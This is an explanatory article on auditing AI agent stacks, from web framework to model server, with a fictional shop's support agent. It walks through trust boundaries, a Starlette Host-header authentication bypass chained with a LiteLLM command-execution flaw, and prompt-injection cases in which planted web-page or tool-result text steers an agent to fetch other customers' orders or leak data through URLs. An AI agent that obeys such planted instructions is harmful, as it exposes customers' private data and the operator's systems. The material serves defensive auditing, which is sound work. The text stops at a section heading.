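# Security auditing of AI agent stacks, from web framework to model server

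## The parts of an AI agent stack and the path of one request

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. The model only produces text. When an agent looks up an order or reads a web page, other programs receive the user's message, send it to the model, read the reply, run any tool the reply names, and return the result to the model for another round. The agent stack is all the software used to get from the user's request to the agent's action. It includes a web framework (the library that receives web requests and passes each to the right function), often a gateway that holds the keys used to access models, a model server that runs the model, an agent framework that runs the loop between model and tools, and the tools themselves.

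A company that deploys an agent usually writes only a little of this code and installs the rest from open-source projects. In a security audit, people methodically examine such a system for ways to make it do things its owner did not intend to allow. Web developers have known about many of the defects, such as a missing key check, for decades. The newer part is the setting, a chain of several servers, most of which hold valuable secrets, with a model in the middle whose output can become a database query.

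### The example deployment

A fictional online lamp shop runs a customer-support agent. The shop's developers wrote the front end, including the agent loop, with FastAPI, a Python web framework. The front end sends model requests to LiteLLM, a gateway, which forwards them to vLLM, a model server that accepts images and audio as well as text. The agent has two MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. One queries the order database and the other fetches web pages. The developers downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload models. They also keep a paid account with a commercial model provider in case their own model server fails. Only the front end accepts connections from the internet.

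| Part | Job | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (FastAPI) | Receives customers' messages, runs the agent loop | Key that signs login sessions; one gateway key; an access token for each MCP server |
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | Sends each model request to a suitable model | Master key; records of every key it has issued; the model server's key; the commercial provider's key |
| Model server (vLLM) | Loads the model and computes answers | Its own API key; a Hugging Face token for restricted downloads |
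| Database MCP server | Looks up orders | Password to the order database |
| Web MCP server | Fetches pages | None, but it sits inside the shop's private network |
| Model | Files of numerical weights that the model server loads | None |

### The request reaches the front end

A customer logs in, reports that a lamp arrived broken, gives the order number, pastes a link to a photo and asks whether the warranty covers the damage. The browser sends this as an HTTP request with a path such as `/chat`, headers and a body that contains the message.

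The first program to touch the request is a small web server called Uvicorn, which passes it to the shop's FastAPI code through ASGI, the Asynchronous Server Gateway Interface. ASGI is the standard contract between Python web servers and the frameworks and applications behind them. ASGI Team's *ASGI Documentation* (2026) splits the work in two. A protocol server handles the network connection and translates it into structured messages. An application does everything else, and for ordinary web traffic the server calls it once per request with three arguments:

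- `scope`, a dictionary that describes the request: its method, path, headers and so on
- `receive`, a function through which the application collects incoming messages, such as the body
- `send`, a function through which it returns the response, in one piece or many

The path in `scope` omits the query string (whatever follows a question mark), and its encoded characters are already decoded. But the headers arrive as the client wrote them, including duplicates, so a strange header value can get deep into an application unless some layer checks it first.

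The request passes through middleware before it reaches the function that will answer it. Middleware is code that inspects every request on the way in and every response on the way out. In ASGI, each piece of middleware looks like an application to the server outside it and like a server to the application inside it, so developers can stack as many layers as they like. The order is easy to get wrong. FastAPI's *Middleware* explains that the layer added last is the outermost and sees each request first. If the shop's developers add a login check and then a logger, the logger will record requests that the login check later rejects.

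The shop's middleware rejects any request without a valid login session. The framework then uses the request's path to choose a function and checks that the body has the right structure. FastAPI can confirm that the photo link is a well-formed web address, but this check doesn't show that the address is safe to visit. The front end never visits it. The function adds the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the gateway with its gateway key.

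### The gateway chooses a model

The front end uses a virtual key, which the gateway issued and which works only there. The shop's web code therefore never needs to hold the commercial provider's key, and the administrator can cap or cancel the virtual key without changing anything upstream. The administrator creates virtual keys with the master key. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes the master key as the gateway's admin key, so it is probably the most valuable secret in the deployment.

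LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes what happens next. The gateway looks up the virtual key in a cache (in memory or in Redis, a fast data store) and queries its PostgreSQL database only if the cache has no entry. It checks that the key is valid and within its budget, then applies separate rate limits to the whole server, the key, the user and the team. A router picks one of the deployments that share the requested model name. If the call fails, the router retries on another deployment of the same model, and if those fail too, it can fall back to a different model. The gateway then translates the request into the chosen provider's format. It records the spending in the background after sending the response.

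None of these checks concerns what the message contains. They establish that the front end may spend the shop's money on a model call.

If the chosen provider accepts web addresses, LiteLLM forwards the photo link unchanged. Otherwise, LiteLLM downloads the image itself, up to 50 MB by default, and sends the provider the image data as text. In the example, vLLM accepts links, so LiteLLM forwards the link. But if the shop's model server is down and the fallback provider doesn't accept links, LiteLLM downloads the image from an address that a customer chose. An auditor who looked only at the normal route would miss this outgoing connection.

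### The model server computes a reply

vLLM loaded the model's weights when it started and now waits for requests. This one arrives at a path beginning with `/v1`, and vLLM compares the key in it with the API key that the shop configured. According to vLLM's *Security*, that comparison happens only for paths under four prefixes, and other functions on the same server answer without any key. The key in the request belongs to the gateway. The customer's login stayed behind at the front end, so in this deployment the model server has no means of telling one customer from another.

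The server downloads the photo, decodes it, and runs the model on the image and text together. The model outputs a request to use a tool, containing the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number from the customer's message. vLLM can also be set up to call tools itself, but the feature is off by default and the shop left it off. The server sends the reply back through the gateway to the front end, which decides what to do with it.

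### The tools act

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent, here the front end. The host runs one client for each MCP server, and the server offers the tools. Model Context Protocol assigns the security decisions to the host, which controls the connections, handles user consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not see the other servers. The shop's database server therefore receives an order number, but not the photo or the complaint.

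Clients use tools mainly through two kinds of message, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. With `tools/list`, a client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes. The front end fetched these lists earlier and gave them to the model, so the model could select the order lookup. With `tools/call`, the client sends the name of a tool and the arguments that the model supplied. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has kept no session between calls, so each request carries everything the server needs to handle it. Over HTTP, the tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway between the client and server can allow or block a call without reading the body.

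Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. But the protocol's own access control system, which uses tokens based on the OAuth standard, is optional, according to the authorization section of the same version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One compliant MCP server may therefore require a token while another relies on something else, or on nothing that an outsider could detect, so an auditor has to inspect the server itself. The shop turned tokens on, so the protocol requires each of its servers to reject any token that was not issued specifically for that server.

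The database server checks the token, checks that the order number fits the schema, runs a query with its own database password and returns the order. The model copied the order number from the customer's message, and nothing in the protocol checks that the order belongs to the customer who logged in. If the shop wants customers to see only their own orders, its developers have to write that check themselves.

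The front end adds the order to the conversation and sends everything through the gateway again. This time the model returns a tool call to the web server for the manufacturer's warranty page. The web server fetches the page from the address the model wrote and returns its text, the front end makes a third model call, and the customer gets an answer. One message led to three passes through the gateway and the model, two tool calls and at least one download of a photo. Text that the shop didn't write entered the conversation through the customer's message and the web page, and the photo brought in outside data as well. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the shop has nobody in that role.

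### One framework under five servers

FastAPI is built on another framework, Starlette. FastAPI's *Features* says it is "actually a sub-class of Starlette", meaning that it takes over Starlette's code and adds to it. Other parts of the shop's stack also depend on Starlette. CERN's *vllm 0.21.0* lists FastAPI as a dependency of vLLM. Installing the MCP software kit for Python also installs Starlette and Uvicorn, according to Model Context Protocol's *Installation*. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) lists LiteLLM among the large projects affected by a single Starlette flaw. If the shop's two MCP servers use the Python kit, all five of its servers run Starlette, each from its own installed copy and quite possibly in different versions.

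AI agent stacks most likely use ASGI because it suits the way language models respond. WSGI, the older Python standard, lets an application take one request and return one response, which is enough for a web page. Language models produce an answer piece by piece over many seconds, and users like to watch it appear. ASGI allows this because it can keep a connection open and send many messages over it. Starlette and FastAPI were also popular ASGI frameworks in Python, which most AI developers already used. An auditor can apply knowledge of one framework to almost every part of the stack, but any defect in that framework also affects those parts.

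### What an audit is, and what it isn't

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work that answer different questions.

In a vulnerability scan, a program automatically compares installed software versions with a list of published flaws, or sends prepared probes to a server and looks for responses that indicate a flaw. A scan of the shop would report an outdated copy of Starlette within minutes. It would almost certainly not report that the order lookup lacks an ownership check, because the shop's developers wrote that code and its flaws aren't on any public list.

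In a penetration test, people attack a running system within agreed limits to see how far they get. A tester might log in as one customer, ask about another customer's order and receive its details. This proves that the defect exists, but the test covers only the routes the tester had time to try.

Auditors read the code, configuration and design. At each point they ask who can make a request and what the software checks, then report what they found and how to repair it. In practice, audits, scans and penetration tests overlap, because auditors also run scanners and penetration testers often read code.

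Testing the model's own behaviour differs even more from an audit. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a web page telling the agent to look up other people's orders. A model evaluation measures how often the model follows the instruction. An auditor assumes that it sometimes will and checks what data the database server would then return. A model that scores better on the evaluation follows such instructions less often, but the server would still return the same data when it does.

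The Starlette flaw illustrates the difference between an audit and a scan. In early 2026 the security firm X41 D-Sec was auditing vLLM under the management of OSTIF, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges security reviews for open-source projects. A senior expert at X41 found the flaw by manual analysis in Starlette, a framework that vLLM depends on. X41 had to understand the flaw before it could write the scanner and code-search rules that it later published to find the same weakness elsewhere.

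The flaws an audit finds also have to be fixed. When OSTIF's founder offered the vLLM project a free review on its forum, the project replied that it most needed people to help fix issues (Derek_OSTIF, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*).

### Advisories, CVEs and scores

An advisory is a published notice of a flaw that typically names the affected versions, the fixed version and any workaround. For example, X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) covers Starlette from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 1.0.1.

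A CVE is the public identifier that most flaws receive, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. This flaw is CVE-2026-48710, and GitHub, the code-hosting company, assigned the number, according to the record at GCVE (2026). Other databases add their own labels. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 161* (2026) lists three other names for the flaw, so a careless count across databases could count it as four flaws.

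CVSS is a formula that scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. X41 gave this flaw a 7. OSTIF objected that the rating in GitHub's advisory severely understates the danger to projects built on Starlette.

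## Trust boundaries and how to map them

A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes between parties with different rights, so a program must check it. A party is a person, an organisation or a program acting for one of them, and its rights are what it may read, change or trigger. In the lamp shop, the database MCP server can read every order, but a customer may see only their own. An order number passing between them therefore crosses a trust boundary, which is where the shop's missing ownership check belongs.

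A network boundary, usually enforced by a firewall, limits which machines can open connections to each other. It often coincides with a trust boundary, as at the shop's front end, but either can exist without the other. If the shop runs vLLM on two machines, messages between them cross a network, but vLLM gives both machines the same rights. The shop's instructions and the customer's message are in the same prompt, inside one program, but their authors have very different rights.

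An operating system puts a process boundary between running programs so that one can't read another's memory, but this doesn't limit what each program may do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an MCP server on a user's machine runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it. A stranger may have written that server, so a trust boundary belongs between the two, but by default nothing enforces it. Auditors place trust boundaries according to the rights each party ought to have, then check whether the software upholds them.

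An attack surface is the set of points where a particular attacker can supply input, so it changes with the attacker's position. For a stranger on the internet, the shop's attack surface is the front end plus any photo or page that the agent downloads. Someone who has taken over the web MCP server can also send requests to the gateway. The trust boundaries are the same for both attackers, which is a good reason to map them first.

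Model output is harder to place, because the model has no rights of its own and its output depends on everything in the conversation. When a tool call arrives, the front end can't determine whether the shop's instructions, the customer's message or a web page caused it. The safe rule is to give the output no more rights than the least trusted author whose text the model has read. In the shop, that author is the customer at first, and a stranger once the agent has fetched a web page.

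### The mapping procedure

The auditor begins by listing the components and versions on the running system, which may differ from those in the code repository's dependency file. The list should also include settings, because a single setting can add an entry point. With `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, vLLM's web server offers a function that runs arbitrary methods on the engine, and `--grpc-port` opens a second port with no authentication or encryption. Plugins can also add web routes, and the vLLM project warns that a plugin can silently replace a built-in route, so the auditor should list the routes on the live server.

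The risks also depend on the protocol version. MCP's security guidance describes attackers who steal a session identifier and use it to pose as the client. Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions, so that danger applies mainly to servers that still run an older version.

Next, the auditor draws the data flows, starting by following one request to the end. The auditor also adds flows that no customer starts, such as model downloads, and rare flows, such as the gateway's fallback to the commercial provider. The gateway's model list may not show every destination. In one setup with vLLM behind the gateway, LiteLLM forwards requests for unlisted models to the server named in an environment variable.

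Each crossing then gets a row that records:

- who calls
- how the caller proves its identity
- what the receiver validates
- which secrets lie behind the crossing
- what happens if the caller lies

For downloads and replies, the untrusted party is whoever supplied the data, even though the receiver opened the connection. The last entry usually takes the most work, because the auditor has to trace a false value through every program that later handles it.

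Finally, the auditor tests each check listed in the rows. vLLM's `--kv-ip` option was meant to confine one internal interface to a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath, listened on every network interface regardless of the address the operator set. An auditor who read only the configuration would have recorded a restriction that didn't exist, but a list of open ports would have exposed the error.

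Documentation can also mislead. vLLM's security page lists `/inference/v1/generate` both among the paths that require the API key and, further down, among those that an attacker can use without one. An auditor can check which is correct by sending one request without a key to their own server.

### The lamp shop's map

The table assumes that the shop has split its model across two vLLM machines. It shows the checks as the documentation and configuration describe them, before any testing.

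| Crossing | Proof of identity | What the receiver validates | What lies behind it | If the sender lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer → front end | Login session | Session; structure of the message | Session-signing key, gateway key, MCP tokens | A forged session opens another customer's account |
| Front end → gateway | Virtual key | Key, budget, rate limits | Master key, issued keys, provider's key | A thief with the key spends the shop's money up to the cap |
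| Gateway → model server | vLLM API key | The key, on some paths only | Hugging Face token | Anyone who can reach the server can run or pause the model |
| Commercial provider → gateway (fallback) | Provider's web certificate | Format of the reply | The agent's tools, through the front end | A false reply becomes a tool call |
| Customer's photo link → model server, or gateway on fallback | None | Download size; domain only if the shop sets a list | Private network | The server contacts an internal address |
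| vLLM machine ↔ vLLM machine | None | No check of the sender | Hugging Face token, model weights | An intruder may run code on both machines |
| Hugging Face → model server | Publisher's account name | File structure | Hugging Face token, model server | A tampered model answers customers, or its files run code |
| Model output → database MCP server | Front end's token | Token; format of the order number | Database password | The server returns someone else's order |
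| Model output → web MCP server | Front end's token | Token; format of the address | Private network | The server fetches an internal page |
| MCP servers' descriptions and results → model | Server's address and certificate | Structure, at most | Everything the agent's tools can reach | Text in a result steers the next tool call |
| Database MCP server → database | Database password | Permissions of that database account | All orders | A hijacked server reads whatever the account can |

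The customer's identity appears only in the first row. Every later program identifies another program, and most would accept a request made for the wrong customer.

The tests follow from the last column. The auditor creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's order. From the web MCP server's machine, the auditor tries to connect to every internal port and sends the model server a request with no key. To test whether the agent can reach the private network, the auditor puts a harmless page on an internal address and asks the agent to read it. If the agent returns the page's text, the flaw described in the web server's row is real.

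### Crossings that maps tend to leave out

Maps drawn from an architecture diagram tend to omit the traffic between machines running vLLM. These machines exchange intermediate results and control messages. The vLLM project calls all of this traffic "insecure by default" and leaves the operator to isolate the network. Much of the traffic uses PyTorch's distributed features, which send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and omit authorisation for speed. Single-machine deployments can have the same weaknesses, because vLLM can use these features there too.

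The vLLM maintainers have followed this division of labour. They decided not to fix a remote code execution flaw in multi-machine setups of vLLM's old engine, because the engine was already off by default and the fix was invasive. They recommended a secure network instead, according to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*. The network is therefore the only protection for anyone still running that setup.

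vLLM can also spread its work across a cluster with a framework called Ray, and it treats the whole cluster as one trust domain. In some setups it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker, including Hugging Face tokens and cloud keys, unless the operator lists exceptions. Suppose the shop rents its worker machines from a company that it wouldn't give those keys to. A trust boundary then runs through the middle of the cluster, and vLLM does nothing to enforce it.

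Model files come from another party, but they are easy to miss because a model looks like part of the model server. Besides the weights, they include configuration that affects how the server behaves, and some file formats can run code when a program loads them. vLLM's own cache raises the same problem because vLLM loads cached files without cryptographic integrity checks, and some of their formats allow arbitrary code. The project assumes that nobody untrusted can write to the cache and advises operators to protect it like the vLLM installation itself. If the shop keeps the cache on shared storage, everyone with write access to that storage needs a row in the table.

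Access control is required when model output is passed to a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) explains what this involves for tools that keep state between calls. Such a tool may give the model an identifier, say for a shopping basket, to use in later calls. MCP treats this identifier as "a name, not a capability". Knowing it gives the caller no right to the basket, so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

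The shop's order number is also just a name. But the database server receives a token that identifies the front end, which is allowed to look up any order, so checking the token on every call would stop nothing. The front end has to take the customer's identity from the login session and send it separately, and the database server has to include it in the query. Asking the model to fill in a customer number would not work, because the model might copy one from the conversation.

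Tool arguments can also leak data. Zenity, a security company, describes attacks in which a prompt makes the agent put sensitive information into the arguments of a seemingly legitimate tool call, such as an email. MCP recommends that clients show users the arguments before making a call. This helps when the user is the likely victim, but in the shop the user may be the attacker.

For descriptions and results returning to the model, the protocol requires less of clients than of servers. It only recommends that clients validate results before the model reads them, and even a careful client can check little beyond structure. It can confirm that a result has a text field, but an instruction hidden in that field will still pass. Descriptions are also third-party text, and a server may change its list of tools over time, so a review at installation doesn't cover later wording.

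MCP servers can annotate their tools, for example to mark a tool as read-only. A server can apply that label to a tool that deletes files, so real guarantees have to come from network controls or sandboxing (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An earlier Model Context Protocol overview says that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles "at the protocol level", so the people who build the host and the servers have to enforce them.

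### When "internal only" stops being a boundary

Even if the shop's model server is internal only, it needs a strict check on callers unless every program on the private network acts only for the shop. The web MCP server is on that network and fetches whatever address the model writes, and the model may take the address from a customer's message or from a page it has just read. A stranger who can't connect to the model server may therefore still be able to get a request sent to it from inside the network. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice.

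A draft that one contributor submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, cites public reports of this flaw in two deployed MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that controls a browser. The web-fetching server passed addresses to its download code without checking where they led. How much an attacker gains depends on the tool. One that only reads pages can leak internal text, while a browser may also hold somebody's login sessions. A tool that runs code can expose more. For example, vLLM's optional demo code interpreter runs model-written programs in a container that, by default, may be able to reach the local network, including the unprotected PyTorch services.

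An attacker can reach internal addresses without a browsing tool. MCP clients fetch several URLs when they set up authorisation, and a malicious MCP server can supply internal ones. In the shop, vLLM also downloads photos from URLs that customers provide. Moving the web MCP server to a safer place would leave both routes open.

The developers mistakenly treated a network boundary, "internal only", as a trust boundary. Once outsiders can influence a program on the network, a trust boundary lies between that program and everything it can reach. The shop can either make each internal service check its callers or remove the program's network path to those services. PyTorch's traffic has no authorisation to turn on, so only removing the path works there. The web MCP server should then have a route to the internet but none to the rest of the private network, or send its requests through an egress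 proxy, a server that inspects outgoing connections and refuses internal destinations.

Closing the path inward doesn't stop data from leaving. The developer Simon Willison calls an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". According to MCP's article on annotations, researchers demonstrated the danger using a malicious description in a calendar event, together with a calendar server and a separate tool that ran code on the user's machine.

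The lamp shop meets all three conditions with just two ordinary tools. The order lookup provides private data. The web tool provides untrusted content and a way to send data out, since a web address can contain an order's details and the site's owner will see them. An ownership check on orders would limit a hostile page to the current customer's data, but wouldn't protect that customer. The shop could prevent this leak by letting the agent fetch pages only from a short list of manufacturers' sites. An auditor who looked at each tool alone would miss the problem, so the audit has to cover which tools share a conversation as well as the individual rows.

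### Published threat-modelling methods

Security engineers call this kind of work threat modelling, and several published methods can guide it. The classic is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a data-flow diagram and consider these threats for each element or interaction. Applying STRIDE to the shop's table raises questions that the five entries don't cover. Considering repudiation, for example, shows that the model server's records can't identify which customer caused a request, because all customers share the gateway's key.

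Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent is at once a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor. The objection is reasonable if the diagram shows the agent as a single box, but much weaker if the analyst draws the agent loop, the stored conversation, the model and the tools separately, as the table does.

MAESTRO addresses the same complaint in more detail. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides agent systems into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the market where agents meet users, and lists threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers in three domains. For the shop, MAESTRO is most useful for finding parts missing from the map, such as logs that contain customers' messages and the container images from which the servers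 start. Many of its other threats, such as fake ratings in an agent marketplace, don't apply to the shop.

OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it. The list is based on common risks rather than one particular system, so it works best as a check on a finished map. For each risk, the auditor looks for the rows of the map where it could occur. If there are none, the map may be missing a boundary crossing.

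MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one collaboration produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, along with a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS helps most with the table's last column, because it shows what attackers have done at similar crossings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which MITRE runs, used ATLAS to map attacks on the autonomous agent OpenClaw and looked for techniques that several attacks depended on. Blocking one of those techniques interrupts more than one attack.

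Researchers disagree about how well these methods suit agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE and OWASP's work can't trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools, and applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent instead. *ATAG* (2025) criticises MAESTRO and an earlier OWASP threat model for favouring high-level models over operational practice. Both criticisms seem fair. For a stack like the shop's, the useful combination that takes the least work is probably to apply STRIDE to each row and ATLAS to the consequences, then check for omissions with MAESTRO and the OWASP list.

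There is little evidence that such methods find more flaws. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using STRIDE with a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, of which the researchers counted 12 as correct. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, and the researchers counted all of them as correct. The STRIDE team's other 15 threats weren't classed as wrong, but most likely lacked a concrete attack scenario or vulnerability. With one team per method, the result is only suggestive, but it's a reason not to judge a threat analysis by how many threats it lists.

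*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram with teams that examined each interaction. The second group did somewhat better, but the difference in productivity and precision was not significant, according to the review of the experiment in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). The experiment also didn't count the threats that teams missed, which an auditor would most like to know. The same review notes that practitioners agreed, based on informed opinion rather than measurement, that threat analysis makes products more secure.

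For AI systems, *STRIDE-AI* (2026) combines ATLAS, an OWASP list and a US government risk framework. It reports a case study in which mitigations cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%, but this shows only how well the fixes worked on one system. None of these studies compared auditors with and without a threat model.

The evidence on how maps go wrong is better. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) examined the work of student teams over three semesters. In two of those semesters, most teams with middling scores had drawn only a high-level diagram that left out some trust boundaries and components. Students aren't professional auditors, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent stack, where a single box labelled "AI agent" can hide most of the crossings in the shop's table.

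## When two layers read the same request differently

In vLLM versions before 0.22.0, a request without a key that was normally refused could succeed if the sender altered its Host header. The key check still ran, but it examined a different path from the one the server then acted on. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the key check works just because vLLM refuses a request without a key.

An interpretation conflict occurs when two components derive different values from the same input. It becomes a security flaw when a check uses one value and the action it guards uses the other. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as CWE-436.

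Ordinary tests expose a missing check, such as the lamp shop's missing ownership check on orders. They don't expose an interpretation conflict, because the two layers interpret ordinary input the same way and differ only on input built to be ambiguous. Adding the missing check fixes the first defect, but a second check doesn't fix an interpretation conflict if it reads the same wrong value.

### How Starlette rebuilt the address

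A browser that opens `https://example.com/foo` sends the path `/foo` on the first line of the request and the name `example.com` in the Host header. Applications sometimes need the whole address, for example to build links, so Starlette reassembles it as `request.url`. Before version 1.0.1, Starlette joined the scheme (`http` or `https`), the Host header and the path, then parsed the result back into separate parts.

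In a web address, the host ends at the first `/`, `?` or `#`. The path ends at the first `?` or `#`, and a `?` begins the query. The HTTP standard allows none of these characters in a Host header, but neither Starlette nor the usual ASGI servers in front of it rejected them. A client could therefore include one in the header to change where the rebuilt path began or ended. The examples in the table come from X41 D-Sec.

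| Path sent | Host header | Address Starlette rebuilt | Path the router used | `request.url.path` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/foo` | `example.com` | `http://example.com/foo` | `/foo` | `/foo` |
| `/foo` | `example.com/abc?bar=` | `http://example.com/abc?bar=/foo` | `/foo` | `/abc` |
| `/admin` | `foo` | `http://foo/admin` | `/admin` | `/admin` |
| `/admin` | `foo?` | `http://foo?/admin` | `/admin` | empty |

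The router, which chooses the function that answers a request, took the path from the ASGI `scope`, not from the rebuilt address. The server had taken that path from the request's first line, so the router always ran the function the client had asked for. Middleware authors used `request.url.path` because it was convenient and gave the same path when the Host header was normal.

The last two rows of the table come from a small application that X41 wrote to demonstrate the flaw. It has a public home page and an admin page with a made-up secret. Its middleware lets a request through if `request.url.path` is empty or `/`, and answers anything else with a 403 (forbidden) error. A request for `/admin` with an ordinary Host header gets the error. If the header ends in a question mark, the real path becomes part of the query and `request.url.path` is empty. The middleware then treats the request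 as a visit to the home page, but the router runs the admin function and the client receives the secret. X41 lists four ASGI servers that can run the demonstration, including Uvicorn, so switching between them would not have helped.

X41's middleware uses an allowlist, blocking every path except those on a short list. Starlette's maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, published an example that blocks only paths beginning with `/admin` (Trylesinski 2026, *CVE-2026-48710*). This middleware can also be bypassed, and more easily, because any false path outside `/admin` will get past it, while an attacker facing an allowlist has to know a path that is on it.

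The mistake can also occur outside middleware. *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, by the researcher nic-lovin, describes a function that uses the rebuilt path to choose which file to return. A caller who controls that path can read files outside the intended folder. Nemesis' *BadHost CVE-2026-48710*, an information page that accompanies a scanner for the flaw, adds that a false path can also lead to wrong decisions about rate limits and payment checks.

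X41 classed the flaw as CWE-436, but Starlette's own advisory, as reproduced in CIRCL (2026), uses CWE-444, the category for HTTP request smuggling. In a typical smuggling attack, a proxy and the server behind it disagree about where one request ends and the next begins. Here a single program held two values for the path of one request, so the broader CWE-436 seems the better fit.

### Why some paths need no key

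Most services must answer some requests from clients that haven't proved who they are. People need to open the login page before they log in. Load balancers, which spread requests over several servers, call a health-check path every few seconds to find out which servers are working, and operators often don't want to give the load balancers a key. Developers therefore write an allowlist of exempt paths into the middleware.

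MCP adds to the list when a server uses the protocol's token system. The server publishes discovery endpoints that tell clients where to get a token. Nemesis points out that the specification requires these endpoints to work without authentication, which gives an attacker a reliable path to put in the Host header. The lamp shop uses tokens on both of its MCP servers, so both have such a path. If their token check runs in middleware and reads `request.url.path`, anyone who can reach the servers could call their tools without a token.

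The exemptions are harmless by themselves, since anyone may read a discovery document. Attackers could exploit them only because the check could wrongly classify a protected path as exempt.

Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory, quotes the check from vLLM version 0.14.0. The check required a key only if the rebuilt path began with `/v1`, so an attacker could get past it with almost any other path, without needing to know a specific exempt one.

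### The audit of vLLM

X41 found the flaw while reading vLLM's code for OSTIF. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security work, paid for the audit. The timeline in X41's advisory covers nearly four months:

- 27 January 2026: X41 identifies the problem
- 4 February: X41 writes a demonstration and contacts Starlette, which replies the next day
- 1 March: Starlette proposes a patch
- 21 May: Starlette releases the patch in version 1.0.1
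- 22 May: X41 publishes its advisory

Besides X41, nic-lovin reported the flaw to Starlette in February, and Nemesis credits a third independent discoverer, Larry Yuan. Since three parties found it separately, an attacker may also have found it before May.

OSTIF doesn't appear to have published the full report of the vLLM audit, so the number and severity of X41's other findings aren't publicly known.

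vLLM's version of the flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-48746. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0 as affected.

The bypass let an attacker use the model at the owner's expense. It did not reveal the API key or run code on the server. It mattered only if the operator had set a key and the attacker could reach the server with a malformed header. According to the advisory, servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were safe.

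In the lamp shop, only the gateway is supposed to call the model server, but the web MCP server shares its network. A customer who persuades the agent to fetch an internal address probably couldn't exploit this flaw, because standard HTTP clients send a well-formed Host header, but an intruder who has taken over the web MCP server could send any header. The map of trust boundaries therefore needs to record how much of a request each attacker controls.

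### From a bypass to control of the gateway

An authentication bypass is as serious as the functions behind the authentication. In LiteLLM, those included a function that could start programs.

LiteLLM lets users connect MCP servers to the gateway, and two endpoints let them preview a server before saving it. Some MCP servers are local programs that the client starts and then communicates with through standard input and output (stdio), so their configuration includes the command that starts them. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the preview endpoints accepted a complete configuration and ran the supplied command with the gateway's own privileges. Any valid gateway key was enough to use these endpoints, because LiteLLM didn't check the key holder's role. LiteLLM fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in version 1.83.7.

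Even without the Starlette flaw, this was a serious problem for the lamp shop. Anyone who stole the front end's virtual key could have run commands on the gateway and read the master key, as well as spending up to the virtual key's cap.

LiteLLM's authentication code also relied on the rebuilt path. According to LiteLLM, a crafted Host header could make that code check one route while the gateway served another, which could give a client with no key access to protected management routes. This weakness has a third identifier, CVE-2026-49468. The security company Horizon3.ai combined the bypass with the command flaw and confirmed on 1 June that someone without a key could run commands on the gateway (*CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, 2026).

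| Flaw present in LiteLLM | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Host header bypass only | A connection that delivers a malformed Host header | Possible use of management functions |
| Command flaw only | Any valid gateway key | Commands on the gateway's machine |
| Both | A connection that delivers a malformed Host header | Commands on the gateway's machine |

The repair was easy to get wrong because the fixes came in separate releases. LiteLLM fixed the command flaw in 1.83.7 but did not fix its own use of the rebuilt path until 1.84.0. Version 1.83.7 also came out before Starlette 1.0.1. An operator who promptly upgraded to LiteLLM 1.83.7 and did nothing more closed the dangerous preview function but remained open to the bypass.

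Attackers have used the command flaw. OSV's record links to its entry in the KEV catalog, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

### What intruders did with gateways

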